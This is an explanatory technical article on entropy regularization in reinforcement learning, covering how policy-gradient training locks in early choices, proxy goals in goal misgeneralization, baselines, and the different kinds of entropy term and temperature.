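# Entropy regularization in reinforcement learning and early commitment to proxy goals

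## Policies, proxy goals and the entropy term

Entropy regularization is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce a program that always takes the same action in a given situation. An entropy term rewards the program for keeping its choices random, so it tries alternatives for longer than it would with the original reward alone. Engineers use the technique mainly to improve exploration. Another hope is that a program that stays random for longer is less likely to settle early on a proxy goal, a stand-in for what its designers want, and is easier to correct if it does.

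### How a policy learns

An agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a number r (the reward) and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it acts is its policy, π(a|s), which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, so as to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

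G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return J by following its slope:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

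In the policy gradient, ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. G_t, the return that followed the action, sets how far to move, and a negative return reverses the direction. The factor γ^t discounts later steps, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E averages over the episodes that the current policy produces. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) set out REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, which uses sampled episodes instead of the full average. Programmers usually subtract a baseline from G_t, such as an estimate of the state's typical return. An action then becomes more likely when its return exceeds the baseline, and the updates are much less noisy.

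The formula has no term for a goal. Training changes the probabilities of actions, and "goal" is an observer's description of where the resulting behaviour leads.

### Two ways to miss the intended goal

Designers write a reward function to express an intended goal. An agent can miss that goal because the reward function is wrong, or even when the reward function is right. People often confuse these two failures, which need different remedies.

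Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game that gives reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the proxy goal of going right also earned full reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

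Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent trained on a correct reward capably pursues a proxy goal in new situations. They distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation. They think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its competence to reach very bad states.

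Two conditions must hold for an agent to pursue a proxy goal competently in new situations. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but not outside it. Almost any real task meets both conditions. Which goal the agent learns then depends largely on which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Proxies tend to be easier because they may depend on simpler features or give reward more often. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

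A flawed reward is a reward function that itself departs from the intended goal. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) write in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that in arguably most problems to which people might apply reinforcement learning, nobody observes the true reward, and the supplied reward "represents an imperfect belief about the goal". One of their examples is a household robot that should satisfy its user but can only infer the user's wishes from what the user does.

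More varied training can fix the coin problem, because "go right" loses reward in even a single level with the coin on the left. Adding levels doesn't fix a flawed reward, since the highest-scoring agent is the one that has learned to exploit the flaw. An entropy term would also have to work differently in the two cases. It might help with a flawed reward merely by keeping the policy short of maximum reward. In the coin game, the policy that maximizes reward is the intended one, so falling short of the maximum only means collecting fewer coins.

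### Why early luck can matter

A reinforcement learning agent trains mostly on the consequences of its own actions, so its current policy determines the data it learns from next. In supervised learning, the dataset stays the same regardless of what the model has learned so far.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the effect in a problem small enough to solve exactly, where the policy has to match the right action to each of several contexts. If the policy currently gets a context right with probability u, the policy gradient for that context is proportional to u(1 − u). In supervised learning, which supplies the right answer every time, the gradient is proportional to 1 − u. At u = 0.01 the two figures are 0.0099 and 0.99, a hundredfold difference, because the policy rarely tries the right action and so rarely learns from it. In the paper's example, training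 had long plateaus on which the policy had mastered one context and made almost no progress on the other. The plateaus also required the contexts to share parameters, so that progress on one set back the other. They disappeared when the training data came from uniformly random actions instead of from the current policy.

Lock-in is worse than a plateau, which eventually ends. In lock-in, further training no longer moves the policy off an early choice, or does so only very slowly. Williams describes a simple learning rule for two actions that is certain to end up always choosing one of them. On average, each update moves towards the better action, but the rule still has some chance of settling on the worse one. Williams compares this to a random walk between two absorbing barriers. A walk that leans towards the right-hand barrier can still hit the left-hand one first, and it then stays there.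 Williams conjectured that the wider family of REINFORCE algorithms carries a similar risk, though typically a small one.

### Entropy and temperature

The entropy of a policy in a given state measures how spread out its choices are:

H(π) = − Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions and natural logarithms, the largest value is about 0.69.

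Take a single state in which each action a earns r(a) and the episode then ends. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes

Σ_a π(a) r(a) + τ H(π)

where the temperature τ is the weight on entropy relative to reward. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − τ (log π(a) + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives log π(a) = r(a)/τ plus a constant that is the same for every action. The soft-optimal policy is therefore

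π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/τ)

or, in short, π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). Over many states the same form holds, as Murphy shows, with r(a) replaced by the expected return after taking a, counting future entropy payments too. Some authors write the rule with the inverse temperature β = 1/τ. Others use α or even β for the temperature itself, so it pays to check before copying a setting from a paper.

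Now let there be two actions, worth 1 and 0. The better one is exp(1/τ) times as likely as the worse one.

| Temperature τ | Odds for the better action | Share of the worse action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 12% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

Cutting the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the probability of the worse action from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 22,000. Every action keeps some probability at any positive temperature, but a training run that samples the state a thousand times will probably never try an action that rare. The scale of the reward matters just as much as the temperature, because the policy depends only on the ratio r/τ. Multiplying all rewards by ten while leaving τ at 0.5 gives the same policy as keeping the original rewards and lowering τ to 0.05.

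The entropy term makes the most difference when actions are equally good. Suppose both actions are worth 1. Without the term, every mixture of the two is optimal, including always taking whichever happened to be rewarded first, so early luck can decide which policy the agent ends up with. Adding the term makes choosing each action half the time the only optimal policy.

The entropy term does not necessarily make a policy trained on the coin levels retain both "go right" and "get the coin" as possible goals. In those levels, both goals require the same movements, so there are no competing actions to spread probability over. The policy can be fairly random from step to step and still head right in every level.

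### Three claims to keep apart

The hope described at the start is really three claims.

1. Entropy delays lock-in. Training takes longer to concentrate the policy on one course of action, and so has longer to find a better one.
2. Entropy changes which goal the policy learns. Where the proxy and the intended goal come apart, a regularized policy pursues the intended goal more often than an unregularized one.
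3. Entropy keeps the policy correctable. If the designers later change the reward, further training moves the policy to the new goal more readily.

Each could be true without the others. A policy might take twice as long to settle and still settle on "go right", because nothing in the training levels penalizes it. A policy might also learn the wrong thing and remain easy to correct. If the rewards in the two-action example are swapped after training, the learner at τ = 0.5 samples the newly better action within the first dozen or so tries and can begin to detect the change, whereas at τ = 0.1 this may take tens of thousands of tries.

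Claims about delay, goal change and correctability also need different evidence. Testing for delay means tracking entropy and return during training. A change of goal is visible only in situations where the goals conflict, such as levels with the coin moved. Testing correctability requires training the policy again under a new reward and measuring how long it takes to change.

The three claims involve three properties that the word "uncommitted" blurs together: randomness over actions, uncertainty about the goal, and willingness to be corrected. An entropy term acts directly on the first. An agent could be quite unsure what its designers want and still act the same way every time. Willingness to be corrected concerns how an agent responds to people who try to change it, and an agent may resist or accept their changes whether it acts at random or always acts the same way.

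### Where the entropy term came from

The entropy term was first used to prevent premature convergence. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) used variants of REINFORCE to search for the maxima of several test functions. One variant, which also tried to maximize entropy, did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks. Williams wrote in 1992 that such algorithms tend to get stuck at local optima, and that some of the variants were designed to prevent this.

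A separate line of work came to entropy from statistics. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer what Pittsburgh taxi drivers cared about from over 100,000 miles of recorded driving. Many distributions over routes fit such data equally well, so they chose the one with the highest entropy. That distribution is "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires", where the constraint is to match the observed driving. Routes with equal reward then get equal probability, and better routes are exponentially more likely, as in the formula above. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended the method to settings where chance affects the outcome of an action and the agent cannot know that outcome in advance. Their solution is ordinary step-by-step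 planning with a softened maximum instead of the usual one.

In this work, avoiding commitment means that a modeller infers no more from someone else's behaviour than the data support, not that an agent keeps its own goals open.

Entropy terms became common in deep reinforcement learning in the following decade. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) added the gradient of the policy's entropy to their update, crediting Williams and Peng with the idea. They reported that it improved exploration by "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". This supports the claim about delay, but it doesn't show what a policy does once pursuing a proxy no longer achieves the intended goal, or how the policy responds to a new reward.

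Eysenbach and Levine question the exploration argument. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce random policies without an entropy term, and that many papers train a random policy but test a deterministic version of it, which is odd if the policy is meant to be random. They argue instead that entropy helps when the reward is uncertain or variable.

The technique has since spread to language models, where the policy is a distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists entropy regularization among the methods for getting varied behaviour from these models. In *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) reviews its use from robot control to reasoning models and warns against assuming that more entropy is better. Low token entropy in a language model can mean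 confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting, and these can't be distinguished by the entropy value alone.

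## How training locks in an early choice

If early luck makes one action more likely, a policy-gradient agent takes it more often, learns less about the alternatives, and may never discover that one of them was better. Theorists have worked out how this happens in very small problems, where they can also calculate what an entropy term changes.

### Sampling and updating in a circle

The simplest setting is a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. The log-odds

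θ = log(p/(1 − p))

are zero when the two actions are equally likely, positive when the policy favours the better one and negative when it favours the worse.

The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary policy gradient so that the step size measures change in the policy rather than in its parameters. When the agent learns this way in a bandit, it divides each update by the probability of the action it has just drawn. With step size α and baseline b, θ changes by α(1 − b)/p after the better action and by αb/(1 − p) after the worse one.

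With b = −1, α = 0.5 and even starting odds, the agent may draw the worse action first. It earns 0, which is above the baseline of −1, so the update makes that action more likely. θ falls from 0 to −1, and p falls from 50% to 27%. The agent now has a 73% chance of drawing the worse action again, which would lower p to 16%. A third such draw lowers it to 9% and a fourth to 6%. The chance of all four in a row is 28%. After four such draws, the agent tries the better action about once in 18 attempts, and each further draw of the worse action lowers that rate.

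On average, this rule moves towards the better action. The expected change in θ is +0.5 on every step, whatever the value of p, because a single draw of the better action at p = 6% would raise θ by 18. But a run that never draws the better action never gets that increase. Training is therefore path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on chance events during the run as well as on the problem.

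### Committal and non-committal baselines

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, use the term "committal behaviour" for this tendency of the learning rule to make the agent's last action more likely, whatever its quality. The tendency depends heavily on the baseline. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so most actions become more likely once the agent has taken them. When it is high, most rewards fall short of it, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat its last action and keeps trying others, which they call non-committal behaviour.

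Programmers usually think of the baseline as a way to reduce noise, so the experiments had to separate the two effects. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some value b*, so baselines equally far above and below b* give equally noisy gradients. Chung and colleagues compared such a pair on a bandit with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy took the worst action 88% of the time and the best less than 1%. With the baseline 0.5 below b*, runs quickly settled on a single action, sometimes the second-best. All 15 runs with the baseline 0.5 above b* reached the best action, though more slowly.

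Some runs also failed at b*, the setting with the least noise. According to a theorem in the paper, the minimum-variance baseline can lead the natural gradient to a worse policy with positive probability on this bandit, while another baseline with a larger variance leads to the best policy with probability 1. This happens because b* can lie below 0.7, and drawing the second-best action then makes that action more likely. If the baseline lies between 0.7 and 1, every draw favours the best action, either by making it more likely or by making one of its rivals less likely.

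The pattern also appeared in a task with many states. The agent started in one of four rooms on a 10-by-10 grid. The two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room held one worth 1. Policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to get stuck. At one setting the agent learned a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more but stayed too random to be fully optimal. With the ordinary gradient the differences were less clear, and in one comparison the baselines that kept entropy higher gave lower returns. For language models, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) similarly predicts that entropy collapses when positive updates outweigh negative ones and rises when they don't.

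### The chance of permanent lock-in

Chung and colleagues measured how often a run gets stuck by training on the two-action bandit with b = −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

They also proved that some of these failures are permanent. For a negative baseline and a starting point θ₀ of zero or below, the probability that the agent draws the worse action forever satisfies

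P ≥ (1 − e^θ₀)(1 − e^(θ₀+αb))^(−1/(αb))

Each draw of the worse action lowers θ by at least α|b|, so p falls exponentially over an unbroken run of such draws. The probability that the run never ends is the product of 1 − p over all the draws. Because p shrinks so fast, this product stays above zero even though it has infinitely many factors.

Take θ₀ = −1, which is where a single unlucky draw left the policy in the example above, and b = −1. The bound gives

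- for α = 0.1: (1 − e^(−1))(1 − e^(−1.1))^10 = 0.632 × 0.0175, or about 1%
- for α = 0.5: (1 − e^(−1))(1 − e^(−1.5))^2 = 0.632 × 0.604, or about 38%

These are minimum values, and multiplying out the probabilities draw by draw gives about 5% and 48%. So at the larger step size, roughly a quarter of runs that start from even odds will never try the better action. Smaller steps are safer because it takes a longer unlucky streak to make the better action's probability negligible, which gives the agent more chances to break the streak.

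### Speed against certainty

A natural response is to use a learning rule that commits more slowly. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure how fast a rule commits by a thought experiment. Force the agent to take action a on every step, and see how quickly the probability left for everything else, 1 − π_t(a), shrinks with the number of steps t. The committal rate κ is the largest power of 1/t that keeps up with it:

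κ(a) = sup { c ≥ 0 : t^c · [1 − π_t(a)] stays bounded as t → ∞ }

The committal rate is 1 if the leftover probability shrinks like 1/t, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1 when rewards are positive, while the natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate.

The critical committal rate is 1. An agent can choose a worse action forever, with positive probability, only if its probabilities of choosing anything else add up to a finite number over time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so at a rate of 1 the agent is certain to try something else eventually. The sum of 1/t² is finite, so at a rate of 2 it may never do so. Mei and colleagues prove that a committal rate of at most 1 on every worse action is necessary for certain convergence to the best policy. This condition isn't sufficient, because a rule that never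 changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

A slow committal rate also slows learning, because the agent has to commit to the best action to finish learning. The paper's trade-off theorem shows that if a rule is certain to converge to the best policy, its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. Any rule with a positive probability of converging faster than that also has some chance of failing permanently.

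The theorem has two conditions. Always drawing the best action must make that action at least as likely as any other sequence of draws would. The rule must also commit to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action. A rule with a baseline between the best and second-best rewards violates the second condition, and so converges to the best action both quickly and with certainty, but choosing that baseline requires knowing the rewards the agent is supposed to discover.

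Mei and colleagues use the trade-off to explain why reinforcement learning results vary so much with the random seed. TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, are based on the natural gradient, so on this account their speed comes with some failed seeds. The paper's remedy is to train several copies and keep the best. If each run has an independent 22% chance of failing, the chance that four runs all fail is 0.2%.

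Chung and colleagues' proofs about lock-in cover only bandits with fixed rewards. Mei and colleagues extend their results to problems with finitely many states, but assume that the agent observes each reward without noise, which they call a significant limitation.

Later work with noisy rewards found that the ordinary gradient can eventually reach the best action without regularization. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this for a constant step size, and *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to any constant step size. But this can take a long time. In the 2025 paper's simulations with four actions, all ten runs succeeded at step sizes of 1 and 10, while one run in ten at a step size of 100 and three in ten at 1,000 were still stuck after a million steps.

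Nearly equal rewards make the problem worse. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time version of the ordinary policy gradient on a bandit with many bad actions and two good ones whose rewards differ by a tiny gap Δ. While the policy is quickly abandoning the bad actions, it also "picks a winner" between the two good ones, more or less at random, long before it has enough data to tell them apart. Avoiding this can require a step size on the order of Δ², which is 0.000004 for the gap of 0.002 in Lattimore's simulations.

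### Whether an entropy term breaks the circle

For two actions, the entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Differentiating with respect to p gives

dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −θ

and since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the chain rule gives

dH/dθ = −θ p(1 − p)

The minus sign means that entropy always pushes θ back towards zero. If the better action earns Δ more than the worse one, the expected reward is pΔ plus a constant, and its slope is Δp(1 − p). Adding the entropy term with temperature τ gives a total slope of

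p(1 − p)(Δ − τθ)

Inside the bracket, the reward term is constant and the entropy term grows in size as the odds move away from even, so the entropy term is larger once |θ| exceeds Δ/τ. With a gap of Δ = 1, the two terms are equal in size at the soft-optimal odds given earlier, which are 7.4 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and 22,026 to 1 at τ = 0.1.

If the policy favours the better action, the reward and entropy gradients point in opposite directions and balance at θ = Δ/τ, the soft-optimal policy. If it favours the worse action, both point towards the better one. The balance point is therefore the only resting point, so in this small problem early luck cannot change where training with exact gradients ends up.

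An early choice can still determine how long training takes. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and entropy terms of the gradient, and it is close to zero when the policy is nearly certain. The natural gradient divides this factor out, leaving Δ − τθ. The table shows how long each method takes to return to even odds from θ = −10, where the agent picks the better action about once in 22,000 tries. The reward gap Δ is 1, and time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, assuming exact gradients and small steps.

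| Method | Without entropy | With τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 22,000 | 4,100 |
| Natural gradient | 10 | 3.6 |

With the ordinary gradient, the entropy term makes escape about five times faster, but escape is still very slow. An engineer who adds entropy after a policy has become nearly deterministic may therefore see little change for a long time. The natural gradient appears to work very well here only because the calculation uses exact gradients. An agent that has to sample its actions can lock in an early choice permanently.

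The entropy term helps that agent because the program can calculate its push from the current probabilities, without waiting for the agent to draw the neglected action. In the earlier natural gradient example with b = −1, if the agent keeps drawing the worse action, each draw pushes θ down by α/(1 − p), while the entropy term pushes it up by ατ|θ|. At τ = 0.5 the two balance at about θ = −2.2, where the better action still has a 10% chance on every draw. The worse action's committal rate drops from infinity to zero, and an endless streak has probability zero. At τ = 0.1 the balance is near θ = −10. The streak must still end, but that may take tens of thousands of draws.

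*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same natural-gradient equation for several agents that learn at once. It describes the effect as a fading memory, in which the influence of past differences in value decays exponentially at a rate set by the entropy weight τ. At τ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, half of that influence is gone after about 140 updates. Without entropy, the log-odds keep the full sum of past influences, including chance events early in training.

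Assuming a fixed reward for each action makes the problem simpler than it often is. In a task with many steps, an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. Entering the far room in the grid is worthwhile only if the agent can then find the goal, so an early habit can keep its alternatives looking poor. When values depend on the policy, training may have several points where it can settle, and the amount of entropy determines which of them remain. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where defection damages a shared environment, Geng and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of entropy removed the outcome in which the agents settle on defection.

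Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much weight on exploration prevents commitment in an extreme case, where the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample from the same policy agrees with it. Their exploration term pulls the policy towards uniform choice, which is similar but not identical to the effect of an entropy term. With ten possible answers, the policy ends up committed to one of them if the weight is below 0.1, and spreads evenly over all ten if the weight is above 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. A weight of 0.18 prevents commitment if the leading answer starts with 20% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, but the weight must be 0.27 if the leading answer starts with 40%. Preventing commitment therefore takes less weight on exploration early in training,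 before one answer has a large lead.

The thresholds are the same for the ordinary and natural gradients. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their ranking. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available, but something in the reward has to move that answer into first place.

### Better baselines and off-policy sampling

Entropy regularization stops a policy from settling completely on a bad action, but Chung and colleagues point out that it also stops the policy from settling completely on the best one. Other methods can keep training from locking in an early choice without this drawback.

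Changing the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so it doesn't change which policy is best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that the natural gradient converges to the best policy with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t, if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward. The theorem also covers noisy rewards, but then it requires a step size calculated from the true expected rewards, which a real agent has to estimate. As the policy concentrates on one action, its expected reward approaches that action's own reward, so drawing the action again reinforces it less and less. The variance of the updates remains unbounded, and the paper concludes that the baseline works by making the updates less aggressive.

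Off-policy sampling addresses the cause more directly. The agent chooses its actions with a separate behaviour policy that keeps trying every action, and corrects each update for the difference between the two policies. The policy it is training can then become nearly deterministic while the agent still collects data on the other actions. Chung and colleagues prove that this makes the natural gradient converge to the best action in a bandit with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest probability in the behaviour policy shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. Mixing a little uniform randomness into the current policy is enough to meet this condition. Schaul and colleagues had earlier found a related effect, in which uniformly random data removed the plateaus in their example.

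The corrections can make updates noisier when the policy is still close to uniform, and they are known to cause instability in longer tasks. The agent also has to keep taking bad actions during training, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator. A value baseline doesn't have this drawback, so it is a sensible first choice. Entropy regularization is useful when the value estimates are poor or the agent can't sample from a separate policy.

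### When the early choice earns full reward

All of these remedies rely on the early choice earning less than the alternative, but a proxy goal may earn just as much. In the coin levels, going right earns the same reward as seeking the coin, so Δ is zero and the reward doesn't push the agent from one goal toward the other, however much data it gathers. The convergence theorems don't cover this case, because Mei and colleagues assume a single best action and *Small steps no more* assumes that no two actions have the same expected reward.

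Early luck matters more when several actions earn the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares training among equally rewarded answers to a Pólya urn, in which every draw of a colour adds more balls of that colour. The final mixture is random and depends heavily on the early draws. An entropy term can counteract this by pulling tied actions towards equal probability. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that, in one cooperative game, training produced policies that treat interchangeable options alike once the entropy weight passed a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2. But in the coin levels both goals call for the same movements, so an entropy term can't balance the goals by evening out the actions.

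A small difference in reward can leave the policy with only a weak preference for the intended goal. Suppose the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, and the proxy's action earns 0.01 less. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the soft-optimal odds are e^0.1 to 1 in favor of the intended goal's action, so the policy chooses it only 52% of the time. Lowering the temperature would strengthen that preference, but it would also weaken the protection against committing too early.

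A policy that locks in on a worse action earns a lower return, so training several copies and keeping the one with the highest return can filter it out. But if some copies have learned the intended goal and others a proxy that earns full reward, their training returns are the same, and picking the highest scorer is no better than picking at random.

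## Choosing an entropy term and setting its strength

Programmers can add an entropy term to training in four main ways. Each term has a weight like τ, but the same weight can produce opposite behaviour because the four terms measure different kinds of randomness.

A small example shows the differences. An agent starts in front of two doors. The left door leads to a passage where the agent has no further choices and receives a reward of 1. The right door leads to a room with four levers, each of which gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. Without an entropy term, the best policy always goes left. The calculations below use a temperature of 0.1 and no discounting.

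### Four kinds of term

The simplest option is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the states the agent has just visited. Mnih and colleagues used one in A3C, an algorithm that trains on many copies of the environment in parallel. At each step, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) (G_t − V(s_t)) + τ ∇H(π_θ(·|s_t))

where V(s_t) is the baseline. PPO's usual bonus works the same way. The return G_t contains only reward, so the agent gets no credit at the doors for any randomness it will have in the room. The log-odds again settle at the reward gap divided by the temperature, here 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the agent goes right 27% of the time. Once in the room, it picks all four levers equally often.

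Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead makes entropy part of the return:

Σ_t γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)) ]

The values of states and actions then follow the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) ]

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in s before choosing. The average of −log π is the entropy, so V(s) includes the entropy of the choice in s and, through Q, the entropy of every later choice. As *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out, Q(s,a) leaves out the entropy of the current choice, which enters when the algorithm improves the policy. For the soft-optimal policy, the second equation becomes a softened maximum:

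V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The lever room is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.1 × log 4, or about 1.04, which is more than the passage. The agent goes right 60% of the time, even though every lever earns less than the passage does. Unlike a bonus, which counts only randomness at the current step, a maximum-entropy return also counts randomness at later steps, so it changes which states are worth reaching.

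Soft Q-learning estimates Q and chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/τ). Soft actor-critic trains a separate policy network to approximate those probabilities. According to *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, entropy in the policy update stops the spread of actions from shrinking too early, while entropy in the value function raises the value of states where the policy can act randomly. On a simulated humanoid, returns were much more consistent across five runs of the algorithm than across five runs of a deterministic variant. The variant removed both uses of entropy and the random policy, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

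The reward for future entropy can also outweigh the task reward. *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025) added entropy to PPO's reward in a small grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps. With an entropy weight of τ = 0.002, the agent took 10 steps on average, but at τ = 0.003 it took 148, because every extra step added more entropy reward.

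Choe and Kim's remedy is to estimate the reward and entropy returns separately and give entropy its own discount factor, γ_H. When γ_H is zero, only the entropy of the current choice counts, as with an ordinary entropy bonus. Raising γ_H gives future entropy more weight. At τ = 0.004, the average route was 252 steps with γ_H = 0.99 and 12 with γ_H = 0.9. They also trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on 100 new levels. The mean normalized score was 0.54 with γ_H = 0.8, compared with 0.42 for PPO with an ordinary bonus. Including some future entropy seems to help agents play unfamiliar levels, though this experiment did not test whether they had learned proxy goals.

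The third option is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The agent maximizes reward minus τ times

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

and the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy, as Taricco notes. The penalty therefore rewards randomness but also charges for actions that are rare under the reference.

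The penalty preserves the reference policy's biases as well as its variety. Suppose the reference policy goes right at the doors 10% of the time, and in the room pulls the first lever 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. All levers earn the same, so the agent keeps the reference policy's lever probabilities. At the doors, the odds against going right are 9 × e to 1, so the agent goes right only 4% of the time.

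With a uniform reference over n actions, the KL divergence is log n − H, where H is the policy's entropy. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing entropy if every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length. Otherwise the two can differ, because an entropy bonus rewards extra steps and extra options, whereas a KL penalty never adds reward. In the example, the agent with a KL penalty and a uniform reference still goes right 27% of the time, even when the return includes future penalties.

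Some algorithms penalize distance from the previous version of the policy instead of from a fixed reference. This slows commitment but doesn't prevent it. If one action's value exceeds another's by a constant Δ, each full update multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued action over the other by exp(Δ/τ). After k updates the odds have grown by exp(kΔ/τ), so the policy still converges to a deterministic one.

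The fourth option rewards the entropy of the states the agent visits:

E[return] + τ H(d_π)

where d_π(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. Two examples are *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (2019) and *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). The agent usually has to estimate d_π from experience, whereas it can compute the entropy of its actions directly.

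Random actions don't guarantee wide coverage. On a circular track of 100 cells, an agent that always steps clockwise has zero action entropy but visits every cell equally often. An agent that steps either way at random has maximum action entropy, yet after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 cells from where it started. In the door example, if the term measures entropy over the places the agent reaches with its first move, the agent goes right 27% of the time but has no reason to vary which lever it pulls, because every lever ends the episode.

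The next table shows how training with each term changes a policy that initially chooses evenly between the doors and among the levers.

| Term | First change at the doors | Final share going right | Final choice of lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toward left | 0% | Any mixture |
| Entropy bonus | Toward left | 27% | Even |
| Maximum-entropy return | Toward right | 60% | Even |
| KL penalty, reference described above | Toward left | 4% | First lever 97% |
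| Entropy of states reached | Toward left | 27% | Any mixture |

### Fixed temperature and reward scale

The simplest way to set the temperature is to keep it constant. The right value depends on the size of the rewards. If the doors and levers earned ten times as much, the gap between them would grow from 0.1 to 1, while the entropy of the lever choice would still be worth 0.14. Under the maximum-entropy return, the share going right would fall from 60% to 0.02%.

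The first version of soft actor-critic kept the temperature at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a factor tuned for each task. *Soft Actor-Critic* lists factors of 5 for four simulated robots and 10 and 20 for two humanoids. When the scaled rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. When they were too large, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck at a poor local optimum.

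A setting that works early in training may not work later. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) that the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves, and the best amount of entropy changes with it.

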